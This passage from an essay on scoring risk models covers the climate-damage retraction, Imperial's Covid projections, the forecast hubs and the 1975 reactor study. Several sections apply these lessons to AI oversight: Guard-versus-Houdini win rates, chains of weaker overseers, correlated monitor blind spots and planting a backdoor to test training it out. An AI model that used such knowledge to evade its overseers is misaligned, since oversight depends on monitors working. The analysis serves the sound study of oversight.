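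Kotz, Levermann and Wenz told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the issues raised. They corrected the Uzbek data, adjusted their method and allowed for the links between neighbouring regions. Their estimate of mid-century damage fell from 19 to 17 per cent, and its range widened from 11–29 per cent to 6–31 per cent. The estimated chance that damage under high and low emissions would have diverged by 2050 fell from 99 to about 90 per cent. Nature decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction. The three retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

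The small change in the main estimate is only partly reassuring. Kotz and colleagues changed their method as well as their data, so we cannot tell from the 17 per cent figure how much correcting the data alone would have changed the estimate. They also calculated the original range of 11 to 29 per cent on the assumption that the data were sound, so it did not include the risk of data errors.

A simple check, leaving out each country in turn and repeating the calculation, would have shown how much the result depended on Uzbekistan. Similarly, leaving out one model at a time in the MIT oversight games would show whether any of the failure rates depended heavily on a single model.

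## The Imperial College Covid-19 projections of March 2020

Nobody will know for decades whether DICE is right about climate damage in 2100. Epidemics run their course much faster, but people still disagree about whether the projection from the best-known Covid-19 model was wrong. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything about the virus. Britain went into lockdown a week later.

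### An epidemic in a simulated country

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020) adapted an existing simulation of pandemic influenza. The model is individual-based, meaning it tracks each simulated person instead of calculating totals for the whole population. Household sizes and members' ages come from census data, and household locations come from detailed population maps. Children go to schools with realistic class sizes, and adults commute realistic distances to work.

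In the model, people caught the virus at home, at school or work, or through chance meetings in the community, which were more likely between people who lived near each other. With the team's settings, each of these three routes accounted for about a third of infections. Infected people with symptoms were 50 per cent more infectious than those without, and anyone who recovered was immune, at least for a while.

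Two other assumptions largely determine the number of deaths. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. The team set it at 2.4, based on how quickly the epidemic had grown in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. The infection fatality ratio is the share of infected people who die. Data from China, adjusted for the ages of people in Great Britain, gave 0.9 per cent overall, ranging from 0.002 per cent for children under ten to 9.3 per cent for people over 80.

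A rough calculation by hand comes close to the main result. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share z of the population that eventually catches the virus satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

With R₀ at 2.4, z, the share of people who are eventually infected, is 88 per cent. The Imperial simulation gave 81 per cent, probably in part because people in the same household or school keep meeting others who have already caught the virus. If 81 per cent of about 65 million people are infected and 0.9 per cent of those die, the death toll is about 470,000. The simulated households and schools therefore have little effect on the 510,000 figure. They matter much more for comparing policies, such as closing schools and isolating the sick.

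### The conditions attached to each figure

Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, while suppression shrinks it by reducing the average number of people each infected person infects to below one. The table gives their results for Great Britain with an R₀ of 2.4.

| Response | Main conditions | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care |
|---|---|---|---|
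| None | Nobody changes their behaviour, and overwhelmed hospitals cause no extra deaths | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity |
| Best mitigation | For three months, the sick isolate and their households quarantine; over-70s keep their distance for four; every patient gets treatment | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Strongest suppression | The sick isolate and their households quarantine throughout; general distancing and school closures switch on and off for two years | 8,700 to 39,000, depending on how early the measures start | Within capacity |

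For the United States, mitigation reduced the total from 2.2 million to between 1.1 and 1.2 million.

The mitigation figure is based on the assumption that every patient can be treated, although demand for critical care in the same simulation reaches at least eight times capacity. Projected deaths would presumably have been higher if the simulation had hospitals turning people away. The assumption that nobody changes their behaviour raises projected deaths, because frightened people avoid one another without being told to. The team called this scenario the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour".

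The projected number of deaths was also uncertain. Without any response, the total rose from 410,000 to 550,000 as R₀ increased from 2.0 to 2.6. The fatality ratio had a wider range, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. If deaths are proportional to this ratio, that interval alone gives a range of about 230,000 to 790,000.

The comparison between policies was less sensitive to the model's assumptions. The best mitigation package prevented about half of the projected deaths whether R₀ was 2.2 or 2.4, and Ferguson and colleagues report that the relative effects of the policies barely depended on the fatality ratio.

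### A projection judged as a forecast

When Britain's death toll was about 50,000, The Independent addressed readers who might think the warning of 250,000 deaths had proved false. It explained that the figure was for Britain without a lockdown.

Some of the confusion came from the report's wording. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they "would predict approximately 510,000 deaths", and they used "predict" both for scenarios they considered likely and for ones they considered unlikely. This made it easy to quote the number without its conditions, as if it were a forecast.

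The actual death toll cannot show whether the 510,000 figure was accurate, because the conditions it assumed did not hold. The suppression scenarios are easier to compare with events, since Britain did adopt general distancing, school closures and isolation of the sick. People remember the Imperial projections as too high, but those that assumed policies closest to Britain's were too low. England alone had about 48,000 deaths by 1 July 2020, more than the simulation projected for all of Great Britain over two years under the strongest suppression policy with R₀ at 2.4.

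Faster growth at the start probably explains some of the difference. An R₀ of 2.4 and an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next imply that infections double about every five days:

6.5 × ln(2) / ln(2.4) = 5.1

Later Imperial estimates, which The Independent also cites, put infections in the UK at about 14,000 on 3 March, 200,000 on 14 March and more than 1.5 million on 23 March. On those figures, infections were doubling about every three days.

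### Reproducing the results and varying the inputs

The Imperial team did not publish its code immediately, so outsiders could not at first check that the program produced the reported numbers. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, later ran a rewritten version, CovidSim, and confirmed the main results (Imperial College London, *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*). CODECHECK (2020), a scheme for independently rerunning research code, published his certificate in May. The University of Cambridge pointed out that Eglen did not review the epidemiology. His check shows that the numbers follow from the program and its inputs, but not that the inputs are realistic.

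In 2021, computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań tested how much CovidSim's results depended on its inputs. They counted 940 parameters in the program. Many of these, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the Covid-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 parameters in trial runs and selected the 19 that affected the results most. They then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, using different combinations of values for those 19.

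In the scenario for which *Report 9* gave 8,700 deaths, the new runs averaged nearly twice as many, and a few gave five or six times as many. The spread in the results, relative to their average, was about three times the spread in the inputs. In the other scenario, which had a higher R₀ and later action, it was about twice the spread in the inputs.

Three inputs accounted for roughly half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before sick people isolated, and how much social distancing reduced contacts. The first is a property of the virus, but the other two depend on how people behave, which nobody could have measured before the policies began.

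These wide ranges still did not match the recorded deaths well, because the real epidemic took off sooner than the simulated one in both scenarios. The scientists concluded that varying the parameters was not enough and that uncertainty about the model's structure and the choice of scenario also mattered, much as Pindyck had argued about climate models. They added that Ferguson and colleagues had never claimed their settings would match the deaths of the following months.

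### How people's responses change the outcome

People respond to a warning, and their response can prevent what it describes. A government may close schools, and families may stay at home before anyone orders them to. The textbook equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose people reduce their contacts by the same proportion throughout an epidemic that starts with an R₀ of 2.4:

| Reduction in contacts | People infected by each case at the start | Share eventually infected | Change in deaths |
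|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 88% | None |
| 25% | 1.8 | 73% | 17% fewer |
| 50% | 1.2 | 31% | 64% fewer |
| 60% | 0.96 | Almost nobody | Almost no deaths |

The effect of people's caution is small at first, then grows quickly as the average number of new infections per case approaches one. A modest mistake about how cautious people will be can therefore make a projection badly wrong. The caution also has to last, because infections can rise again when people relax.

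This makes 510,000 a poor baseline for measuring what the lockdown achieved. Subtracting the actual deaths from it credits the lockdown with lives saved by precautions that people would have taken anyway. To judge the lockdown, we would need to know how many people would have died if the government had done nothing and the public had reacted on its own. Ferguson and colleagues expected such a reaction but did not model it.

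Researchers can still test parts of the model separately, such as the fatality ratio, and forecasts for the next few weeks are easier to test because behaviour has less time to change. But a warning about a disaster that people then prevent will always be hard to score. Tegmark's estimate of a 90 per cent risk from AI has the same problem, because it applies only if AI stays unregulated. If governments regulated AI and no disaster followed, critics could call his estimate a failed forecast, and supporters could say that regulation had worked.

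### The report's part in the British lockdown

Wood, a statistician writing in the Spectator, says that Ferguson's modelling inspired the government's decision to lock down. The timing makes this plausible, since the government announced voluntary measures, including self-isolation and social distancing, on the day *Report 9* came out and made the lockdown compulsory on 23 March. But Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had already informed policy in the preceding weeks, so the publication date is weak evidence of when officials learned of them.

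The projected death toll was not new either. Grey and MacAskill report that on 2 March the government's pandemic modelling committee had warned of more than 500,000 deaths. The committee included Ferguson and John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, the other main centre of epidemic modelling for the government. Britain did not lock down for another three weeks, so the figure was evidently not enough by itself to prompt a lockdown.

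Ferguson and colleagues wrote on 16 March that they had ruled out mitigation only in the previous few days. Experience in Italy and the UK had doubled the expected need for critical care, and the National Health Service had become more certain about how many beds it could provide.

This argument had a wide margin for error. Under the best mitigation policy, demand would exceed capacity at least eightfold. If the fatality ratio were at the bottom of its range and hospital demand fell in proportion, demand would still be more than three times capacity. Officials could see that the hospitals could not cope without knowing whether the estimate of 250,000 deaths was right. The MIT oversight estimates have no comparable margin, since changing the overseer's assumed head start can turn probable failure into probable success.

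In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, reported on the government's decisions and rejected the criticism that the lockdown was a mistake. Its summary, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), says that all four UK governments had received "clear and compelling advice" to impose a lockdown, and that without one the growth in infections would have caused an unacceptable loss of life. The summary does not single out *Report 9*. Hallett (2025) explains in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that scientific advice mainly reached ministers through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, whose job was to present a consensus across disciplines.

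The evidence indicates that the Imperial work played a substantial role, especially in the case against mitigation, but not that one simulation caused the lockdown. Infections were rising quickly, and the inquiry concluded that a lockdown had become unavoidable by the time officials first considered it.

The inquiry also found that the governments had not looked seriously enough at the harm a lockdown would do to society, work and the economy. *Report 9* could not supply that assessment, because it warned that suppression would have enormous social and economic costs but left them out of its analysis. Its conclusion that suppression was "the only viable strategy" was based on deaths and hospital beds alone.

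### The inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths

The inquiry then produced a disputed estimate of its own. It concluded that the compulsory lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 per cent. The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by the Imperial group that used a different model from the one in *Report 9*. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) distinguishes between prospective and retrospective modelling. The 23,000 figure is retrospective, because the researchers fitted their model to what had happened and then changed the date of the measures.

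The size of the estimate is unsurprising if infections were growing quickly. If infections double every d days, acting a week earlier means acting when there are 1/2^(7/d) as many. If the epidemic then follows the same course from that lower starting point, deaths fall by 50 per cent for a doubling time of seven days, 62 per cent for five days and 80 per cent for three.

Other estimates were of similar size. An earlier version of the Imperial analysis, quoted by the Science Media Centre, estimated that locking down one week earlier would have cut deaths from 36,700 to 15,700. The 95 per cent interval for the lower toll was 8,900 to 26,800, so the earlier lockdown could have prevented about 10,000 to 28,000 deaths. A separate study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, put the reduction at about 34,000 deaths by 1 June.

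All of these depend on the growth rate of infections before the lockdown, which Wood disputes. He and his colleague Ernst Wit redid an Imperial study but let the rate of transmission vary more freely over time. They found that infections were probably already falling before the lockdown, and they saw no sound basis for using the model to estimate how many people would have died if the lockdown had begun on a different date. Both analyses used largely the same data on deaths, so the disagreement is mainly about the model's structure.

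Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson also argued that the inquiry, in presenting the figure, had treated speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). UnHerd (2025) cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by an average of only about 3 per cent, and called it implausible that one extra week of lockdown could have almost halved them. But an average across countries is weak evidence about the effect of timing in one country where infections may have been doubling every few days.

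The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who had advised the UK and Scottish governments, accepted the inquiry's conclusion about timing but called the modelled figure more contentious. In an article carried by allAfrica, he wrote that historians distrust claims about what would have happened, and that putting them into equations makes no difference.

The most specific criticism came from Ed Humpherson, head of the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation. In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, he objected that a sentence in the inquiry's executive summary was too confident in stating that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" by 48 per cent.

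Humpherson also found that the inquiry had misdescribed the scenario by attributing the whole reduction in deaths to an earlier lockdown. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the scenario had moved both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures a week earlier, to 16 and 9 March respectively. Moving only the lockdown would presumably have saved fewer lives, because the voluntary measures were already slowing the virus in the week before it. If Wood is right that infections had begun to fall before the lockdown, the difference could be large.

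Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted some of this in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He agreed that "established" was too definitive and noted that the full report said more cautiously that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths. He promised stricter checks on statistics in the inquiry's future summaries. He also argued that the conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. Woolhouse, who gave evidence himself, supports him on this. He recalls that most witnesses who thought the lockdown came too late favoured a date one week earlier.

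Connah's answer about the voluntary measures is weaker. He wrote that the Imperial paper had not made this part of the scenario clear, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". But the confirmation does change the meaning of the 23,000 figure, which estimates the benefit of starting the whole response a week earlier. The inquiry has no separate estimate for the lockdown alone. This may not affect the conclusion that the government acted too late.

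## Covid-19 forecasts and scenarios checked against what happened

A forecast of next week's deaths is easy to check, unlike *Report 9*'s figure of 510,000 deaths. During the pandemic, American researchers checked such forecasts from dozens of models in every state, every week for a year and a half.

### One format for every forecast

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of forecasts. Any team could submit forecasts made with any method, provided it used the Hub's format (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). For each place and week, a team could give up to 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities, here from 1 to 99 per cent. The Hub published every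 file with a time stamp, so anyone could check that a forecast came before the outcome.

A pair of quantiles forms an interval. For example, the outcome should fall between the 2.5 and 97.5 per cent quantiles 95 per cent of the time. Interval coverage is how often it actually does. If a team's 95 per cent intervals contain the outcome only 60 per cent of the time, the team is overconfident.

Coverage alone would reward vague forecasts, since a team could get almost perfect coverage by forecasting between zero and a million deaths every week. The Hub's researchers therefore also used an interval score, which penalises wide intervals as well as misses. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the score is

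- u − l when y is inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) when y is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) when y is above it

Lower scores are better. Suppose a team's 50 per cent interval is 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die. The width adds 20 and the miss adds 4 × 10, for a total of 60. A wider interval of 25 to 75 would have scored 50. If 50 people had died, the narrow interval would have scored 20 and the wide one still 50. A narrow interval therefore scores better on average only if it contains the outcome often enough. The final score is a weighted average of the scores for all of a team's intervals and the error of its median forecast.

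Deaths are harder to forecast in some places and weeks than in others, so a score means little without a comparison. The Hub's naive baseline predicted that each coming week would have as many deaths as the most recent week, with a spread based on past weekly changes. A model that cannot beat this baseline is no more useful to officials than the latest death count.

### Forecasts of deaths

The main evaluation, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022), covered 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The Hub itself produced two of them, the baseline and an ensemble that combined the teams' forecasts. Seventeen of the other 26 models had less error than the baseline.

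Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts for one week ahead. The baseline got worse even faster:

| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's average error score | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Lowest average error score of any model | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |

The best score (lower is better) was 30 per cent below the baseline's for forecasts one week ahead and 43 per cent below it for forecasts four weeks ahead. The models became less accurate at longer range, but they improved more on what officials could have guessed without them. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at that range was about three to four times their error at one week.

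For most of the period, the ensemble took the median of the teams' values at each quantile. It had 39 per cent less error than the baseline, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 90 per cent of the time. Coverage for the individual teams ranged from 31 to 93 per cent. The two best teams came close to the ensemble, with 36 and 37 per cent less error than the baseline, but officials could not have known in advance which teams those would be. The ensemble was also the most consistent, since a median is rarely the most extreme value and so is rarely the best or the worst. It ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, although it made the single best forecast less often than any other model.

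The ensemble was less accurate at turning points than these averages indicate. It tended to forecast too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95 per cent intervals contained the observed number of deaths less than 80 per cent of the time.

### Forecasts of cases

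The Hub's record on cases was worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts and found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. The share of reported case counts that fell within the 95 per cent intervals dropped below 50 per cent as cases grew in winter 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, reported cases fell outside the 95 per cent interval for most places, even one week ahead.

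Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because people test positive before they die. Forecasters could use recent case counts to predict deaths, but they had no similarly reliable early signal for cases.

The teams' overconfidence made the problem worse. The baseline, which always predicted no change, scored better than most teams when cases were rising or falling quickly. According to Lopez and colleagues, this was only because its prediction intervals were wider.

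### How to score a scenario

When a scenario projection turns out wrong, the model may be flawed, or the conditions the scenario assumed may not have held. To test the model, researchers first have to find scenarios whose assumptions were close to what happened.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compares a sister project's projections, made three to twelve months ahead, with what happened. The hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, each with four scenarios. Most rounds combined high and low settings for two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the spread of a new variant.

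Howerton and colleagues could compare 19 of the 28 factors with later data, and the real value fell between the two settings for 14 of those 19. They then picked the 21 of 56 scenarios that were closest to reality, one or two from each of the 14 rounds. They also discarded every week after an unexpected variant became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projections. Only 31 per cent of the projected weeks, counted across all scenarios, were usable.

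In those cases, the combined projection's 95 per cent intervals contained the actual outcome about 79 per cent of the time, against about 40 per cent for a typical single model. The paper's abstract describes this coverage as "near target levels". That is generous, because the intervals missed about one time in five when they should have missed one time in 20.

Realistic assumptions did not guarantee an accurate projection. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the projections with the most realistic assumptions were not the most accurate, so some of the accurate ones were probably right by luck. For Delta, the assumptions about how easily the variant spread were reasonable, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people changed their behaviour when cases were low.

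### Britain's Omicron scenarios

In December 2021, British modellers had only a few weeks of data on Omicron. The government's pandemic modelling committee, SPI-M-O, summarised several groups' scenarios for England in its *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021). "Plan B" was the set of restrictions already in force, which England kept through the peak. The "steps" were stages of England's reopening earlier that year. The last row gives the highest seven-day averages, from *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*.

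| | Peak hospital admissions a day | Peak deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Restrictions equivalent to Step 2 | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Restrictions equivalent to Step 1, the strictest | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |
| What happened under Plan B | 2,040 | 253 |

Both peaks were below the bottom of the Plan B range and within the range for the strictest restrictions.

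SPI-M-O had written beside its table that the figures were "not forecasts or predictions". But a paper in the evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) used the same ranges to describe what sticking to Plan B "would mean". The paper listed the uncertain assumptions, but a minister could easily have read "would mean" as a forecast.

The committee had assumed that people would react as they had to similar measures in the past. In *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, Keeling and Dyson (2024) estimate that changes in behaviour roughly halved transmission during December. They also estimate that an Omicron infection was about half as likely as a Delta infection to put someone in hospital.

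Forecasters could not tell from early data how much these two changes would matter. In Keeling and Dyson's simplest model, the height of the peak depends on how fast infections grow, how long people stay infectious, how many people can still catch the virus and what share of those infected need hospital treatment. Early case counts give a good estimate only of the growth rate. With the model's default settings, 4.4 per cent of the population catches the virus on the worst day if infections grow at a rate of 0.4 a day, and 1.9 per cent if they grow at 0.2. If the share needing hospital treatment also halved, peak admissions would be 78 per cent lower than in the faster-growing case. When Keeling and Dyson refitted a more detailed model to successive sets of data, most of its projections did not match the true peak until 11 January, ten days after admissions had peaked.

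The committee's near-term forecast was much more accurate. The same statement said England was "highly likely" to have 1,000 to 2,000 hospital admissions a day by the end of the year, and the seven-day average reached 2,040 on 1 January, just above that range. Many of those patients had already caught the virus when the committee wrote, so it had the same kind of early signal as the American teams forecasting deaths.

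The wide range of the scenarios caused a public argument. In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, the journalist Fraser Nelson noted that they ran from 200 to 6,000 deaths a day. He had asked the chairman, Graham Medley, whether the modellers left out plausible scenarios that would not require a lockdown. According to The Spectator Australia, Medley answered that they generally modelled what officials asked for, and that decision-makers were mostly interested in situations that called for a decision. In a joint reply, Medley and other committee members wrote that the worst case gets the most attention but is only one of many possible futures.

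That is a fair defence of each scenario, but Nelson's criticism of the set as a whole was reasonable. If officials choose scenarios because they require a decision, the range shows what to prepare for, not what is likely. SPI-M-O gave no probabilities for its scenarios, so readers could not tell whether 6,000 deaths a day was a serious possibility or a remote one.

### Near-term tests for oversight models

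The success rates that Engels and colleagues calculated are also projections. No leading AI company is known to have run such a chain of overseers, so there is no outcome to compare the rates with.

Forecasts of a permanent loss of control are even harder to test. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance at 1 per cent a year and another at 10 per cent. A safe year favours the first forecaster by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.90), and even 20 safe years in a row would favour the first by less than 7 to 1. If control is lost for good, it is too late for the result to improve anyone's forecasts.

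Researchers can instead score an oversight model on predictions that can be checked every few months. The most obvious candidates are the win rates of unreleased AI models. Before a release, researchers would publish intervals for how often each existing Guard will beat the new model playing Houdini, as a function of the new model's general ability score. After the release, they would run the games and calculate coverage and interval scores. The natural baseline is a forecast that the new model will play exactly as well as the strongest one so far.

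For example, suppose a Guard beats the strongest existing Houdini 30 per cent of the time, and the new model is 100 points higher in general ability. If Houdini's game score rises by one point for each point of general ability, the Elo formula predicts that the Guard will win 19 per cent of its games against the new model. The baseline predicts 30 per cent. If one of these predictions is right, 200 games will be enough to tell which one about 19 times out of 20.

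Researchers could run a similar test now by fitting the lines to the ten weakest of the 14 models in the MIT study and predicting the results of the four strongest. This would be less convincing than a forecast published in advance, because the results already exist and could influence the choice of method.

Companies could also plant known faults in the code that their AI systems write, then forecast what share the overseer will catch next month. This test would be closer to real work, though a planted fault may be easier to spot than one that a capable system has deliberately hidden.

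The Covid-19 record suggests scoring forecasts for the largest jumps in AI ability separately. A model could forecast well through a long series of small improvements and still fail when a new system is much stronger than the last, which is when a developer would most need the forecast.

Accurate win rates would support the straight lines in the MIT calculation, but not its assumption that a defeated Houdini can serve as a trustworthy Guard. Researchers could test that assumption by planting a backdoor in a stronger model, predicting how often the backdoor will survive a weaker overseer's attempt to train it out, and then having the overseer try.

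## The 1975 reactor risk study and AI risk models that use its methods

By the early 1970s, US commercial reactors of the usual water-cooled types had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. Engineers had no meltdowns to count, so they calculated the chance of one from the failure records of pumps, valves and operators. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, produced a famous and badly oversold number in 1975. Researchers are now applying the method to AI.

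### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree begins with something going wrong and branches as each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safeguard and traces back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often each safeguard fails, then put those figures into the event tree.

A hypothetical reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years on average. An emergency system then has to cool the core. It has two pumps, either of which is enough, and a signal that starts them. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the signal fails 1 time in 10,000. Emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the signal fails. If the core melts, the containment building around it fails to hold the radioactivity 1 time in 10.

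If the pumps fail independently, they both fail 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from flooding in a room they share. Each pump still fails 1 time in 100, but floods alone disable both 1 time in 1,000.

| | Pumps fail independently | A tenth of pump failures come from flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail when needed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
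| Emergency cooling fails when needed | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 850 |
| Core melts, per year | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 8,500 |
| Large release of radioactivity, per year | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 85,000 |

The reactor easily meets the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year that the NRC later proposed for core damage if its pumps are independent, but misses it if they share a room. Testing each pump separately would not reveal the problem, because each one is equally reliable in either case.

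Two AI monitors built on the same underlying model could share a blind spot and fail together, like equipment in the flooded room. When failures tend to coincide, the MIT chain is more likely to succeed because it needs every step to work, but a system of backups is more likely to fail because it needs only one success.

### The reactor study's comparison with meteors

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of reactor accidents in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the agency's regulatory work in January 1975 and published the results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

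Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary gave more prominence to comparisons with other dangers. The team estimated a 1 in a million chance per year that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many in a US city. They put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

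These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. A table elsewhere in the summary gives about 170 extra cancers a year after an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year. Thirty years at that rate would mean about 5,000 cases, although the rate would fall over time. The summary gives the chance of ten or more early deaths as 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, so the comparison with meteors probably counts the same accident as fewer than ten deaths.

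The summary also gave an uncertainty range of about a factor of five either way for accident probabilities, so the chance of 1,000 deaths could be anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 5 million per year.

### What the Lewis review found

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that its error ranges were "greatly understated" but could not say by how much.

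They found some mistakes that made the estimated risk too high and others that made it too low. Rasmussen's team had too little data on many failures, used some wrong statistical methods and dealt poorly with shared causes of failure. They probably also gave too little credit to operators, who can improvise during an accident in ways that are hard to model in an event tree.

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 had shown both problems. It disabled several safety systems that should have failed independently, partly because the builders had broken rules about keeping the systems' cables apart. Staff then improvised and saved the reactor. The study, published seven months later, did not identify fire as an important way for accidents to start.

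The study did include a separate calculation of how close Browns Ferry had come to a meltdown. Control of the last four pressure-relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and the analysts wanted to know how likely an earlier failure had been. They assumed that the chance of failure by time t was

1 − e^(−t/τ)

and set τ, the average time to failure, at five and a half hours because that was what had happened. This gave a 63 per cent chance that the valves would fail earlier than they did. But the formula gives 63 per cent for any observed time used in this way, since t/τ is always 1. In fact the valves had stopped working because their shared air supply ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that went 250 miles on one tank of fuel about one chance in seven of going 500 on the next.

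The reviewers still considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more widely, where there were enough data or experts could supply credible probabilities. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could show. The record at the time, 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, was compatible at the 95 per cent confidence level with a rate as high as one meltdown per 67 reactor-years, about 300 times the study's estimate. Nearly all of the reassurance therefore came from the model.

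Lewis and colleagues were harshest about the report's executive summary, the only part that most politicians and members of the public read. They found that it did not really summarize the report, understated the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty, and had a "generally soothing tone".

### The NRC's withdrawal and the accident at Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing the agency's endorsement of the study's executive summary. In it, the commissioners said they no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable but supported wider use of the method that had produced it.

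The NRC told its staff that they could use the study's probabilities to compare alternative designs or requirements, as long as they took the Lewis review's criticisms into account. They could not use them as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They could estimate the absolute chance that part of a plant would fail only if they had enough data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious estimate. The NRC also stopped sending out the study without a copy of the review.

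Two months later, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident rescued the method. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred at Three Mile Island. The year before, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect those findings.

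The accident is weaker evidence about the study's estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year. US reactors had probably run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so if the estimate was right, the chance of at least one core melt was about 2 per cent. The accident is therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low, but it could also have been bad luck. The study's account of how accidents happen proved more useful than its estimate of how often they happen.

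By 1982 the new chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered risk assessment important for licensing reviews, reactor designs and choosing what to inspect. Today the agency combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement, an approach its *Description of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* calls "risk-informed". Wellock thinks the method improved once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were safe.

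### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cybercrime

The most detailed attempt to apply these methods to AI comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. They range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to government hackers stealing secrets. For each kind, they estimated the expected loss per year as

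number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected loss is $50 million a year. Raising each of the four factors by 25 per cent would multiply that loss by 2.4.

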